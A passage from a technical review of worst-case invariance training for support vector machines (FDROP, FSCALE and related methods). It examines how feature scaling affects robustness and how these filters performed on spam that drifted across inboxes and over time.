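2. Sort the words from the lowest contribution to the highest. Put one marker at the bottom of the ranking and another at the top.
3. Multiply the contribution at the bottom marker by (1 − u) and the one at the top marker by (1 − l). These are the reductions in the margin from raising the bottom word's count and from lowering the top word's.
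4. If raising the bottom word's count does more damage, multiply that count by u and move the bottom marker up one place. Otherwise multiply the top word's count by l and move the top marker down one place.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until K counts have changed.

Two markers are enough because the most damaging count to raise is always at one end of the ranking and the most damaging count to lower is at the other. Sorting d words takes time proportional to d log d, and the K comparisons that follow add little to it.

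In the toy spam email, which scores 3.5, the opponent has these options when l is 0.5:

| Word | Margin contribution | Worst factor | Damage if u = 8 | Damage if u = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| viagra | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| free | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| click | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| meeting | −0.6 | u | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| regards | −0.3 | u | 2.1 | 0.15 |

Suppose K is 2 and u is 8. The algorithm first compares the possible reductions in score, 4.2 from "meeting" and 1.5 from "viagra", and multiplies "meeting" by 8, which lowers the score to −0.7. It then compares 2.1 from "regards" with the same 1.5 and multiplies "regards" by 8, which lowers the score to −2.8 and gives a hinge loss of 3.8. If u is 1.5 instead, the algorithm halves "viagra" and then "free", which lowers the score to 2.0 and then to 1.5. The margin is still above 1, so the loss is zero and the email doesn't affect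 the weight update.

The limits l and u therefore determine which weaknesses training corrects. With l = 0.5 and u = 1.5, both kinds of change do damage equal to half the size of the contribution, so the opponent changes the features with the largest contributions, whatever their sign. If u is raised to 8, scaling up a word that counts against the correct class does 14 times as much damage as scaling down a word that counts equally for it. FDROP discourages reliance on a few words that indicate spam, and FSCALE with a large u also discourages reliance on a few words that indicate legitimate mail, because a spammer could repeat them.

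The same effect occurs in training. With u = 8, the worst version of the toy email contains "meeting" and "regards" eight times each, so a training step on it moves the weights of these words towards spam eight times as far as a step on the original email would. Training on legitimate emails that contain these words moves the weights back. In the spam experiment, tuning on separate data selected l = 0.5, u = 8 and K = 10, and FSCALE was more accurate than FDROP.

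FDROP is the case l = 0 and u = 1, where multiplying a word's count by u leaves it unchanged and multiplying it by l deletes the word. The algorithm deletes the K words with the largest positive contributions, or fewer if fewer than K words have a positive contribution.

The modelled spammer does not entirely match a real one. It can reduce a word's count from 1 to one half, which is impossible in a real email, but it can't add an absent word, because any multiple of zero is zero. The algorithm also alters legitimate mail, because it runs on every training example. It will multiply the count of "free" by 8 in an honest email from a colleague, which no spammer could edit. The general loss would let the designer prevent this, because the transformation set may depend on the label, but the definition of FSCALE does not use that option.

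### Ellipsoids and curves

Before Teo and colleagues, researchers had treated several kinds of uncertain input separately, each with its own optimisation problem. The usual way to classify records with missing values is to fill each gap with an estimate and treat it as an observation. In *A Second Order Cone Programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data*, Bhattacharyya, Pannagadatta and Smola instead modelled the uncertain record with a normal distribution and required the classifier to meet its margin constraint with at least a chosen probability κ. When κ is at least one half, this is the same as requiring the constraint to hold at every point in an ellipsoid around the estimate, with a size γ that grows with κ.

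If the matrix Σ describes the ellipsoid's shape, the worst point in the ellipsoid lowers the margin by γ‖Σ^½ w‖. For a sphere, this is the radius times the length of the weight vector. The toy filter's weight vector has length 1.76, so an opponent who could move the counts anywhere within a distance of 1 could lower the email's score from 3.5 to 1.74. This opponent changes every count a little, in proportion to its weight, while FSCALE's opponent makes large changes to a few counts.

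Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the method on three public data sets after deleting half the values from some of the records. Their classifier was only marginally better than the usual practice when half the records had gaps, but clearly better when 90% did. They compared the two using a worst-case error, which suits a method trained for the worst case.

Graepel and Herbrich, in *Invariant Pattern Recognition by Semidefinite Programming Machines*, replaced each training image with the path its pixel values trace as the image rotates. They approximated this path with a polynomial in the angle and required the classifier to put all of it, or a chosen segment, on the correct side. The margin along the path is then also a polynomial in the angle, and the condition that it is never negative can be written as a condition on a matrix, which a semidefinite program can handle. The solution also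 gives the angle at which each important example comes closest to the boundary, although the training data did not include the image at that angle.

Graepel and Herbrich tested this on USPS, a collection of handwritten digits from the US postal service, with 20 training images for each of the 45 pairs of digits. They rotated the two digits in each pair by 10 degrees in opposite directions. The method did better than an ordinary SVM and slightly better than one trained with added copies rotated by 10 degrees. They acknowledge that the second, smaller advantage may be because the other method rotated only a selection of the training images. They left open how to train efficiently with several transformations at once or with kernels.

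Bhattacharyya and colleagues match each kind of set to the optimisation problem it leads to. Teo and colleagues' method needs only a search for the worst point, which for a linear classifier is often simple:

| Allowed versions of an example | Optimisation problem | Search for the worst version |
|---|---|---|
| The example alone | Quadratic program | None needed |
| Blends of a finite list of versions | Quadratic program | Try each version on the list |
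| A region with flat sides, such as all fractional deletions | Quadratic program | Linear program, or sorting in the case of deletion |
| An ellipsoid | Second-order cone program | A formula |
| A polynomial curve | Semidefinite program | Find the lowest point of a polynomial |

For a curve of degree two, the margin is a quadratic function of the angle. Its lowest value over a range lies at one end or at the turning point, so the routine checks at most three angles. Teo and colleagues expected their method to be considerably faster than a semidefinite solver, but they did not compare the running times of the two.

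### Virtual examples and the digit experiment

Adding virtual examples, which are transformed copies of the training examples, slows training considerably. In *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, Burges and Schölkopf describe a faster variant that transforms only the support vectors. These are the training examples that lie on the margin or violate it, and they alone determine the solution, so retraining without the others would produce the same classifier. The method trains an SVM, applies the transformations to its support vectors and trains a second SVM on the result.

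Burges and Schölkopf shifted the support vectors by one pixel in each of four directions, and the error on the 10,000 MNIST test digits fell from 1.4% to 1.0%. The ten classifiers, one per digit, had 19,523 support vectors in total before the change and 44,444 after it. A kernel SVM compares each new input with every support vector, so classification took about twice as long. As a further step, they suggested building known invariances directly into the SVM's objective.

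Teo and colleagues objected to virtual support vectors because it is unclear what objective the two-stage procedure minimises. *Unitary-Group Invariant Kernels and Features from Transformed Unlabeled Data* (2015) gives the procedure some theoretical motivation, since averaging over a group of transformations at least suggests including transformed support vectors. But averaging over transformations is different from guarding against the worst one. An SVM trained on added copies sums the hinge loss over all of them, while an Invar-SVM counts only the largest loss for each example. If three copies of a digit have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and the rest have none, the digit adds 1.0 to the SVM's objective and 0.5 to the Invar-SVM's.

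Teo and colleagues compared the two approaches on MNIST, using 10 to 50 training images of each digit. They used twenty transformations: twelve shifts by one or two pixels, two rotations by 10 degrees, two changes of size by 0.15 and four shears, which slant the image. They trained one SVM on the original images, another on the originals plus all the transformed copies, and the Invar-SVM on the originals with its worst-case loss. With 50 images per digit, the copies enlarge the training set from 500 images to 10,500. Teo and colleagues tested all three classifiers on the standard test set, using a radial kernel, which measures similarity by the distance between images.

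The two methods that used the transformations were about equally accurate, and both were significantly more accurate than the ordinary SVM. The Invar-SVM needed roughly half as many support vectors as the SVM trained on all the copies. The mathematics suggests this is because all versions of an image in an Invar-SVM share one fixed amount of influence, and only those tied for the largest loss receive any. When the copies are added to the training set instead, every copy that reaches or violates the margin can become a support vector.

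The test images were ordinary, undistorted digits. The experiment therefore measures how well knowledge of harmless changes makes up for a shortage of training data, which was its stated purpose. It gives no evidence about how the method performs against an opponent. It also gives no reason to prefer the worst-case loss to adding copies for accuracy, although the worst-case loss did produce a smaller and faster classifier.

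The two methods can produce the same classifier. If C is large enough and some classifier gives every copy of every example a margin of at least 1, both choose the smallest weights that do so. *Learning from Few Samples* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a weakness they share. Its images have two pixels, with (1, 2) in one class and (5, 2) in the other, and a shift swaps the pixels. A linear SVM trained on all four versions draws its boundary where the pixels add up to 5, so its classification depends only on total brightness. A linear Invar-SVM draws the same boundary because it must satisfy the same four constraints.

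Liu and colleagues avoid this with a kernel that compares two images at the shift where they match best. In the two-pixel example, the kernel bends the boundary and increases its distance from the nearest image from 1.41 to 1.58. It searches for the best match both in training and when classifying new images, whereas an Invar-SVM searches over transformations only in training. With 100 MNIST training images, SVMs using this idea and some further additions classified 81.55% of the test digits correctly, compared with 68.33% for convolutional neural networks trained without added copies.

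However, such a kernel doesn't always correspond to a scalar product in a feature space, and when it doesn't, the training problem may not be convex. Liu and colleagues prove that, under a statistical model of the images, this condition holds with high probability for small training sets. On the original MNIST digits, they found that it held for up to about 45 training images with a linear base kernel and about 375 with a polynomial one. An Invar-SVM with an ordinary kernel has no such limit on the size of the training set.

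## What does scaling the features before training do to robustness?

Designers usually rescale features before training an SVM, because the penalty on squared weights depends on the units. A pixel that ranges from 0 to 255 needs a much smaller weight than a feature that is either 0 or 1 to have the same influence, so the penalty favours the pixel. Rescaling therefore affects which features the classifier relies on and what an opponent gains by changing them.

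### Multiplying each feature by a constant

If the designer multiplies feature j by a positive constant dⱼ in every example, the opponents in FDROP and FSCALE can still apply the same sets of transformations, and K, l and u keep their meanings. A feature deleted in FDROP is zero in any units, and in FSCALE, multiplying a count by 8 and by dⱼ gives the same result in either order.

The available classifiers are also unchanged. A weight of vⱼ on the scaled feature has the same effect as a weight of wⱼ = dⱼvⱼ on the raw one, so every margin contribution can stay as it was. Only the penalty differs:

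½ Σⱼ vⱼ² = ½ Σⱼ (wⱼ/dⱼ)²

If the designer multiplies a feature by 10, the penalty for relying on it falls by a factor of 100.

The table shows the consequences for the toy spam email, comparing training on the raw counts with training after the designer multiplies or divides the count of "viagra" by 10. As before, the email is the only training example, with C = 1 and no bias, and it contains "viagra" and "free" twice each and three other words once each.

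| Count of "viagra" | SVM margin, intact email | SVM margin, worst deletion | FDROP margin (K = 1), intact email | FDROP margin, worst deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| Divided by 10 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

When the designer multiplies the count of "viagra" by 10, the ordinary SVM draws 98% of its margin from that word, and deleting it leaves almost no margin. A designer who expects spammers to hide "viagra" might instead divide its count by 10. This makes the word nearly irrelevant, but the SVM then relies more on "free", and the worst single deletion does more damage than with the raw counts. FDROP keeps a margin of 1 after the worst deletion in all three cases, without the designer having to guess which word will disappear. Scaling still affects how FDROP divides its weight among the words, and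 with a smaller C it could also affect how much loss FDROP accepts.

Scaling the features is one way to choose the penalty. *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* reports that a penalty suited to the kind of attack can drastically improve a linear classifier's security.

### Distances depend on the units

Scaling matters more when a model limits the attacker by distance. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek give the attacker a penalty of aᵢ for each unit of change in feature i and add up the penalties. The total equals the sum of the absolute changes after each feature has been multiplied by its aᵢ. A designer who rescales the features and limits the attacker to a fixed distance in the new units has therefore set these penalties, perhaps without meaning to.

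A ball of radius r in scaled units is an ellipsoid in raw units, extending r/dⱼ in the direction of feature j. The most damaging point in it lowers a linear classifier's score by r√(Σⱼ (wⱼ/dⱼ)²). For the toy filter with its original weights, an attack of radius 1 in raw counts lowers the spam email's score from 3.5 to 1.74. If the designer doubles the count of "viagra" and halves its weight, the filter classifies every email as before, but an attack of radius 1 in the scaled units lowers the score only to 2.31. The filter looks more robust because the attacker may now change the raw count of "viagra" by at most half.

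Standardisation subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the same change in raw value becomes larger in a feature that varies less. If the count of a rare word has a standard deviation of 0.1 and that of a common word has 5, one extra occurrence moves the input by 10 units for the rare word and 0.2 for the common one, although a spammer can type either just as easily. A filter that withstands every change within 5 standardised units may therefore have no protection against a single added rare word.

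### When zero no longer means absent

Subtracting the mean causes a different problem for FDROP. Suppose a word has a mean count of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and an email contains it twice. The standardised value is 1.5. If a spammer deletes the word, the value becomes −0.5, but FDROP's opponent sets it to 0, which corresponds to the mean count of 0.5. If the word's weight is v, the real deletion lowers the score by 2v and the modelled one by 1.5v, so training underestimates the damage by a quarter.

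Standardising also lets the opponent make changes that no spammer could make. An absent word has a standardised value of −0.5, so setting this to zero adds half an occurrence. FSCALE's opponent could multiply it by 8 to get −4, which corresponds to a count of −3.5.

One remedy is to have the opponent replace a deleted feature with the standardised value of a zero count, here −0.5. Sorting features by the damage this replacement does still finds the worst deletion. A simpler remedy is to divide by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean. Skipping the subtraction doesn't hurt an ordinary linear SVM with an unpenalised bias, because the bias can offset any constant shift in the features. Dividing pixel values by 255 is also safe, because multiplying by a constant leaves zero at zero.

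Scaling each email to unit length multiplies each feature by a factor that depends on the email's other words, rather than by a fixed constant. The *Dataset Shift* chapter, from the volume edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, did this to its binary spam features. An email with 16 different words then has 16 features equal to 1/4. If FDROP's opponent deletes seven of these features, the other nine stay at 1/4. But if a spammer removes seven words before sending the email, preprocessing sets the remaining nine features to 1/3.

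The real vector is 4/3 times the modelled one, so a filter with no bias and a threshold of zero classifies both the same way. With a bias, it can classify them differently. If the weights of the nine remaining words add up to 1 and the bias is −0.3, the modelled email scores −0.05 and gets through, while the real one scores 0.03 and is caught. If the weights add up to −1 and the bias is 0.3, the filter catches the modelled email and misses the real one.

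The chapter's spam filter had no bias, because adding one made both FDROP and the ordinary SVM less accurate. However, an operator who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms in effect adds a bias, which also makes padding with neutral words effective. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and an email has 16 words, each with a weight of 0.25, so that it scores 1.0. Adding nine words with zero weight shrinks every feature from 1/4 to 1/5 and lowers the score to 0.8, so the email gets through. Without the normalisation, those nine words would not have changed the score.

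Recording only whether a word is present removes the gain from repetition. In the earlier example, FSCALE's opponent defeated the toy filter by multiplying "meeting" by 8, but with binary features eight copies count the same as one. The spammer also has to remove every copy of "viagra" to change that word's feature. Adding an innocent word that was absent still helps the spammer. Training FSCALE on binary features with u = 8 would therefore prepare the filter for values that cannot occur, but not for added words. A milder option is the logarithm of one plus the count, which makes eight copies worth about 3.2 times as much as one.

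### Even weights

Scaling can also spread a classifier's weight across more features. For example, suppose two spam filters each use three binary features that record whether particular words are present. One filter gives them weights of 3, 0 and 0, and the other gives them weights of 1, 1 and 1. A spam email containing all three words scores 3 with either filter. Deleting the first word lowers the first filter's score to 0 but the second's only to 2, and the spammer has to delete all three words to bring the second score to 0. However, equal weights make the filter less accurate if only the first word distinguishes spam, because the other two add noise.

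Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed making the weights of linear filters more even. According to Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, Kolcz and Teo reasoned that a spammer can often guess which words matter most to a filter, so the filter should not give those words too much weight or the less informative ones too little. They expected more even weights to reduce accuracy somewhat on untouched mail.

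One of their schemes, called averaging, trains several linear classifiers on the same emails and averages their weights. For each classifier, it picks a random subset of the features and sets the rest to zero in every email, which amounts to scaling each feature by 1 or 0. A dominant word is missing from some of the subsets, so those classifiers give it zero weight and have to learn from weaker words. The average is a single linear classifier, so filtering an email takes no longer than before. Unlike FDROP, averaging picks the deleted features at random and, for each classifier, removes the same ones from every email.

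Biggio and colleagues recognised averaging as a version of the random subspace method, an established way of combining classifiers. They tested it alongside bagging, which trains each classifier on a random sample of the emails. To measure evenness, they built on a function from Kolcz and Teo, F(k), the share of the total absolute weight held by the k largest weights. With n features, their measure is

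E = 2/(n − 1) × [n − Σₖ F(k)]

E is 0 when one feature has all the weight and 1 when all weights are the same size. The toy filter has an E of 0.61.

They used TREC 2007, a public collection of 75,419 emails, to test two kinds of filter. One was a text classifier with 20,000 words as features. The other set the weights for SpamAssassin, a widely used filter that adds up the results of several hundred yes-or-no tests, of which 549 were relevant. The simulated attacker knew the weights and changed the most influential features first. Accuracy on untouched mail is the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate, for false alarm rates up to 10%, so the best possible value is 0.1. The combined classifiers in this table each consist of 20 SVMs trained on 30% of the features or emails:

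| Filter | Source of weights | Evenness | Accuracy, untouched mail | Robustness compared with single SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Single SVM | 0.233 | 0.0993 | – |
| Text | Random subspaces | 0.251 | 0.0992 | No better |
| Text | Bagging | 0.274 | 0.0997 | Better |
| SpamAssassin | Single SVM | 0.147 | 0.0983 | – |
| SpamAssassin | Random subspaces | 0.434 | 0.0968 | Better |
| SpamAssassin | Bagging | 0.143 | 0.0984 | Similar |
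| SpamAssassin | Developers' default weights | 0.601 | 0.0974 | Much better |

Robustness mostly rose as the weights became more even. Random subspaces helped most with SpamAssassin, where nine tests were far more informative than the others and many of the random subsets left out most of those nine. SpamAssassin's developers had adjusted its default weights by hand because they did not trust the learned ones to be robust. The hand-adjusted weights were the most even of all, but slightly less accurate.

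The benefit depended on what the attacker knew. When the attacker chose features at random, the single SVM was more robust than the default weights, because a random change rarely hits one of the few features that an uneven classifier depends on. An attacker who knew the weights of a text filter trained by logistic regression, another linear method, could reduce the accuracy measure to 0.08 by changing fewer than 20 words. An attacker with a partly scrambled ranking of the features needed to change more than 60, and one with a random ranking needed to change more than 400.

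In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 emails each. They found almost no correlation between how even a classifier's weights were and the average number of words a spammer would have to change to evade it. They suggest that this is because evenness depends only on the weights, not the data.

A small example supports this explanation. A filter with weights of 1, 1 and 1 and a bias of −2.5 is perfectly even, but it gives an email with all three words a score of only 0.5, so deleting one word evades it. A filter with weights of 3, 2 and 2 and a bias of −1 is less even but takes three deletions to evade. The two studies also differ in that Biggio and colleagues compared ways of training on the same large set of emails, while Zhang and colleagues compared classifiers trained on different small samples,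 where the bias and the choice of informative words may have varied more. Evenness may be a reasonable goal when modifying a given filter, but it is a poor predictor of which of two unrelated filters is harder to evade.

Evenness also depends on the features' units. If the designer multiplies each word count in the toy filter by the absolute value of its weight, the weights all become 1 or −1. E rises from 0.61 to 1, but the filter makes the same decisions. Binary features avoid this problem because the attacker can only switch each one on or off.

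Franc, Maček and colleagues (2017), in *Securing Machine Learning Classifiers with Input Hashing Re-Weight Strategy*, tried to even out the influence of features by replacing every number with its hash, a scrambled value that changes completely when the input changes slightly. On simulated network traffic with 27 features, the accuracy of a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, fell from 95.19% to about 94%. They concluded that tricking the classifier had become virtually impossible, but they did not run an attack. Hash functions are public, so an attacker could compute the hashes too. Hashing also removes the information that two numbers are close, so a slightly altered attack may resemble nothing in the training data, and the classifier may miss it.

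### Leaving features out

Feature selection is the extreme case of scaling before training, in which the designer multiplies some features by zero. An attacker gains nothing by changing a discarded feature, but the classifier has fewer features to spread its weight over. Selection methods usually keep the most informative features, which are also the ones an attacker would want to change. The *Dataset Shift* chapter notes that FDROP's opponent resembles a feature selection algorithm, and suggests using the features the opponent tends to delete as a guide to which ones matter.

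Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, measured how the number of features affects evasion. On the Enron email collection, they trained naive Bayes, a neural network and SVMs with linear and radial kernels on the 5 to 1,000 words whose frequencies differed most between spam and legitimate mail. Their attacker could test emails against the filter, with limits on the number of tests and on how much it could change an email. Without an attack, the error typically stopped falling beyond a certain number of features. Under attack, the best number tended to be higher, so a designer who chose the number using untouched mail would discard too many features.

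The attacks did more damage when the spammer could replace a word with an equivalent, such as "money" with "cash", or change a letter or two. To counter this, Li and Vorobeychik merged equivalent words into a single feature, which is present if any of the words is. If "viagra" and "v1agra" are merged, switching between them doesn't change the features. They report that merging made the classifiers significantly harder to evade. It also reduces the number of features without discarding the information in them, but the designer has to anticipate the substitutions.

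Zhang and colleagues instead changed how the designer selects features. Their method scores each candidate feature set by its accuracy on untouched data plus λ times its security, where security is the average smallest change that lets a malicious example evade the classifier. It starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most, or starts with all of them and repeatedly removes one. To measure security, the designer has to simulate attacks on a newly trained classifier for every candidate set. Ranking 500 words this way requires testing about 125,000 sets, each with several rounds of training, but the designer can do this before deploying the filter.

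The experiments used TREC 2007 and a linear SVM with binary features, selecting 100, 200, 300 or 400 words from 500. On untouched mail, the method detected about as much spam as ordinary feature selection at a false alarm rate of 1%. Under attack, it always detected significantly more, whether the attacker knew the filter exactly or had trained a substitute on 500 emails. But even the attacker with the substitute could evade the filter almost every time by changing up to 20 words, if they knew which words the filter used.

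Their second test used an SVM with a radial kernel to detect malicious PDF files, with the counts of 114 structural keywords as features. They capped each count at 100, which limited what an attacker could gain by repeating a keyword, and then divided it by 100, which only changed the units. The simulated attacker could only increase the counts, because objects are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove without breaking the file. Against an attacker who knew the classifier exactly, the new feature selection method usually did better than the ordinary one, but few of the differences were statistically significant. Against an attacker who had only a substitute classifier, the advantage was significant with 23, 46 or 68 features once the attacker could add more than about three keywords.

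The method achieved this mainly by choosing keywords that were more common in malicious files. An attacker who can only add keywords cannot lower those counts to make a file look legitimate. The same preference would be risky in spam filtering, because a spammer can delete or misspell the words that mark a message as spam.

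## Did it improve spam filtering as spam changed?

Two research groups have tested Invar-SVMs on real email that nobody had altered to attack the filter being tested. The group that invented the method trained a filter on one set of mail and tested it on mail from other people's inboxes. A group at the University of Potsdam trained filters on old mail and tested them on mail from later months and years. In both cases the test mail differed from the training mail, so a filter that relied on a few words could fail when those words stopped appearing.

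### Moving a filter to other inboxes

The first test used data from a contest on personalised spam filtering that accompanied the 2006 ECML-PKDD machine learning conference (Bickel, 2006, *ECML-PKDD Discovery Challenge 2006*). The problem behind this kind of task is that publicly available labelled messages do not adequately represent most users' inboxes, as Bickel and Scheffer (2006) describe in *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering based on Biased Samples*.

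The contest data therefore differed from person to person, but did not necessarily change over time. A colleague's name may be the best sign of legitimate mail in one inbox and never appear in another, which has the same effect on a linear filter as deleting the name.

Teo and colleagues trained on 4,000 emails and tested on 2,500 from each of three other inboxes, with a vocabulary of 206,908 words. They chose K, l and u on a separate tuning set with its own 4,000 training emails and 2,500 test emails. They later repeated the test for the SVM and FDROP in their chapter of *Dataset Shift*, edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, using the binary, unit-length vectors described earlier.

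| Test | Classifier | Accuracy (%) | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues | SVM | 74.75 | 83.63 |
| Teo and colleagues | FDROP (K = 14) | 81.73 | 87.79 |
| Teo and colleagues | FSCALE (K = 10, l = 0.5, u = 8) | 83.71 | 89.14 |
| *Dataset Shift* chapter | SVM | 77.20 | 90.02 |
| *Dataset Shift* chapter | FDROP (K = 14) | 86.63 | 94.03 |

AUC is the area under the full curve of detection rate against false alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen spam email scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one.

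In the first test, the SVM misclassified about 1,890 of the 7,500 emails, FDROP 1,370 and FSCALE 1,220. Teo and colleagues compared the SVM with each of the other two using McNemar's test, which is based on the emails that only one of two classifiers gets right. Both p-values were below 10⁻³², so chance differences between individual emails can't explain the gaps. But the emails came from only three inboxes, so the results are much weaker evidence of how the filters would do on a fourth.

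The evidence for FSCALE over FDROP is weaker. FSCALE led by 1.98 percentage points of accuracy, and Teo and colleagues report no significance test for that lead. Between the two studies, FDROP's accuracy rose by 4.90 points and its AUC by 6.24, while FSCALE's lead in AUC was 1.35. If preprocessing explains the difference between the studies, as the chapter says, it mattered more than the choice between deletion and scaling. However, the comparison is not controlled, because the researchers made two preprocessing changes together, retuned the classifiers, and did not run FSCALE on the new features.

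The chapter's plain SVM had a slightly higher AUC than FSCALE had in the earlier test, 90.02 against 89.14, although its accuracy was 6.5 points lower. AUC depends only on how a filter ranks emails, while accuracy also depends on the threshold it uses to separate spam from legitimate mail. The chapter's SVM apparently ranked the new users' mail fairly well but had its threshold in the wrong place. Someone who could label a few messages from each new inbox might have recovered some of that accuracy by moving the threshold, without invariance training.

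Moving the threshold could not have replaced FDROP entirely, because FDROP also ranked the emails better, with an AUC about 4 points above the SVM's in both studies. In the chapter, tuning selected the same C for both classifiers, so they differed only in K. The chapter's result is therefore the cleanest evidence that deletion training helped on this task. The best filter still misclassified more than one email in eight.

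The tuning set probably helped too, because it let the researchers choose K by checking how well a filter trained on one set of mail worked on a different test set. Designers usually can't check this in advance.

### Testing on later mail

In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer tested spam filters on two collections sorted by date, one of 65,000 public emails from 2000 to 2002 and one of 40,000 private emails from 2000 to 2007. They repeatedly trained each method on 200 messages drawn from the oldest 6,000 and measured its AUC on later mail. The Invar-SVM did significantly better than a plain SVM and logistic regression on both collections. Two game-based models that Brückner and Scheffer had developed did better still.

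The plotted AUC values were mostly above 0.98, far higher than in the contest, although the filters had learned from only 200 emails. Years of drift apparently reduced performance less than switching to another person's inbox. But the public collection may have been unusually easy. It combined mail from several sources, including a spam trap and mailing lists, and a filter can score well on such a mixture by learning to tell the sources apart.

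The same study also tested the filters when some errors cost more than others. An email provider can delete the spam it detects after a while but has to store everything else, so missing a large spam message costs more than missing a small one. Brückner and Scheffer compared how much storage each filter required when delivering the same share of legitimate mail. Their Nash model, which could take these costs into account in training, did best at almost every threshold. The Invar-SVM did worse, which they attribute to it being unable to represent costs that differ between the provider and the spammer.

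Two years later, Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, ran a larger comparison on four collections:

| Collection | Emails | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mail from an email provider | 169,612 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Mailing lists, plus spam from a spam trap | 128,117 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| The researchers' private mail | 108,178 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
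| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | April to July 2007 |

The researchers set aside the oldest 4,000 emails of each collection for training. From these they drew 20 samples of 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, and trained every method on each sample. They split the remaining mail into 20 consecutive periods and calculated the F-measure for each one. This is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged emails that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter flags). For each period, they used a paired t-test at the 5% level to determine whether one method had outperformed another. With four collections and 20 periods, they compared each pair of methods 80 times.

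The Invar-SVM beat the plain SVM in 64 periods and lost in two, with no significant difference in the other 14. It beat logistic regression in 41 periods and lost in three. Against Nash logistic regression, which assumes that the designer and the sender move at the same time, it won six and lost 40. The Stackelberg models assume that the sender moves after seeing the filter. The Invar-SVM won 20 and lost 23 against the Stackelberg model with a linear loss, and won 18 and lost 30 against the one with a logistic loss. It won 39 and lost 10 against a third Stackelberg model, in which the sender tries to maximise the filter's loss.

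These scores are weaker evidence than they look because the 80 comparisons are not independent. Within a collection, the same 20 trained filters appear in every period, so a filter that starts with an advantage may keep it in all of them. A score of 64 to 2 is therefore closer to a consistent result on a few collections than to 66 separate confirmations. The scores also count every significant difference equally, whatever its size.

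The F-measure has its own weakness, because a filter can score high on it while raising more false alarms than an email provider would accept. *Prediction Games* (Brückner, 2012), a doctoral thesis that uses the same four collections, reports that 65% to 77% of the emails in them are spam. A filter that flagged every email would therefore have an F-measure of 0.79 to 0.87. On the provider's mail, the plotted results of the real filters lay between about 0.75 and 0.95.

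On TREC 2007, which covers only about three months, most methods performed similarly. Brückner and Scheffer think this is because the mail hardly changed in that time, which fits the idea that the robust methods gain their advantage from drift. (In 2009 they had avoided the standard TREC data because the spam in it had fabricated delivery dates. They used the 2007 collection two years later without returning to this problem.)

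The advantage also depended on the amount of training data. Brückner and Scheffer varied the training set from 50 to 3,200 of the provider's emails. Most of the game-based models had their largest lead with small samples, and the gap between the methods narrowed as the samples grew. An email provider would have far more than 400 messages to train on, but the ECML test shows that a large gain is still possible with 4,000 emails, perhaps because more mail from the wrong source does little to reveal which words will be missing elsewhere.

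### What the opponent was scaling

Brückner and Scheffer call their 2011 baseline an "SVM for invariances with feature scaling", which sounds like FSCALE. But the baseline's opponent probably did not rescale anything resembling a word count.

The emails were binary vectors, so scaling their features produces values that no real email can have. Scaling also does not prepare a filter for added words, but it can still discourage reliance on the words that contribute most to the margin.

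Brückner and Scheffer also say they trained all the methods in a feature space produced by kernel PCA, which replaces the hundreds of thousands of word features with at most one coordinate per training email. Each coordinate is a weighted combination of many words. This change does not affect a plain linear SVM, because the new coordinates preserve the scalar products between emails.

FSCALE does depend on the choice of coordinates, because its opponent changes them one at a time. Suppose there are only two words, and the new coordinates are their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. An email that contains both words has coordinates 1.41 and 0. If the opponent halves the first coordinate, it halves the values of both words. Deleting one word changes both coordinates, to 0.71 and either 0.71 or −0.71, depending on which word is deleted. Limiting the opponent to K coordinates is therefore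 quite different from limiting it to K words.

The description implies that the Invar-SVM's opponent worked in this space. If so, it was not simulating a spammer who edits a few words. In the 2009 study, by contrast, Brückner and Scheffer described applying scaling factors between 0.5 and 1.5 to the word vectors themselves. Brückner's thesis adds to the confusion, because its chapter on Stackelberg games uses the same training and testing procedure but calls the baseline an SVM for invariances with "feature removal". The 64 to 2 result is therefore evidence that some form of worst-case training helped, but it does not show that modelling rescaled word counts helped.

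### The result that went the other way

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, repeated the chronological test on the same four collections. This time they describe the Invar-SVM's opponent as deleting features, as in FDROP, but only from spam. The plain SVM came out ahead:

| Invar-SVM against | Wins–losses, 2011 ("scaling") | Wins–losses, 2012 (deletion) |
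|---|---|---|
| Plain SVM | 64–2 | 20–30 |
| Logistic regression | 41–3 | 29–19 |
| Nash logistic regression | 6–40 | 5–57 |
| Nash SVM | – | 3–57 |

Brückner and colleagues rank the Invar-SVM above the plain SVM in their text, but their own count of wins and losses contradicts this. The thesis contains the same count for these methods, so it is not an independent check.

The plain SVM may have been a much weaker baseline in 2011. It won six comparisons against logistic regression and lost 44 in that study, but won 40 and lost two in 2012. Neither method models a spammer and the collections were the same, so the reversal almost certainly came from how the researchers set up and tuned the classifiers. Some of the Invar-SVM's 64 wins may therefore have been due to poor tuning of the plain SVM. Poor tuning can't fully explain why the Invar-SVM's lead over the plain SVM shrank in 2012, because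 its lead over logistic regression shrank too.

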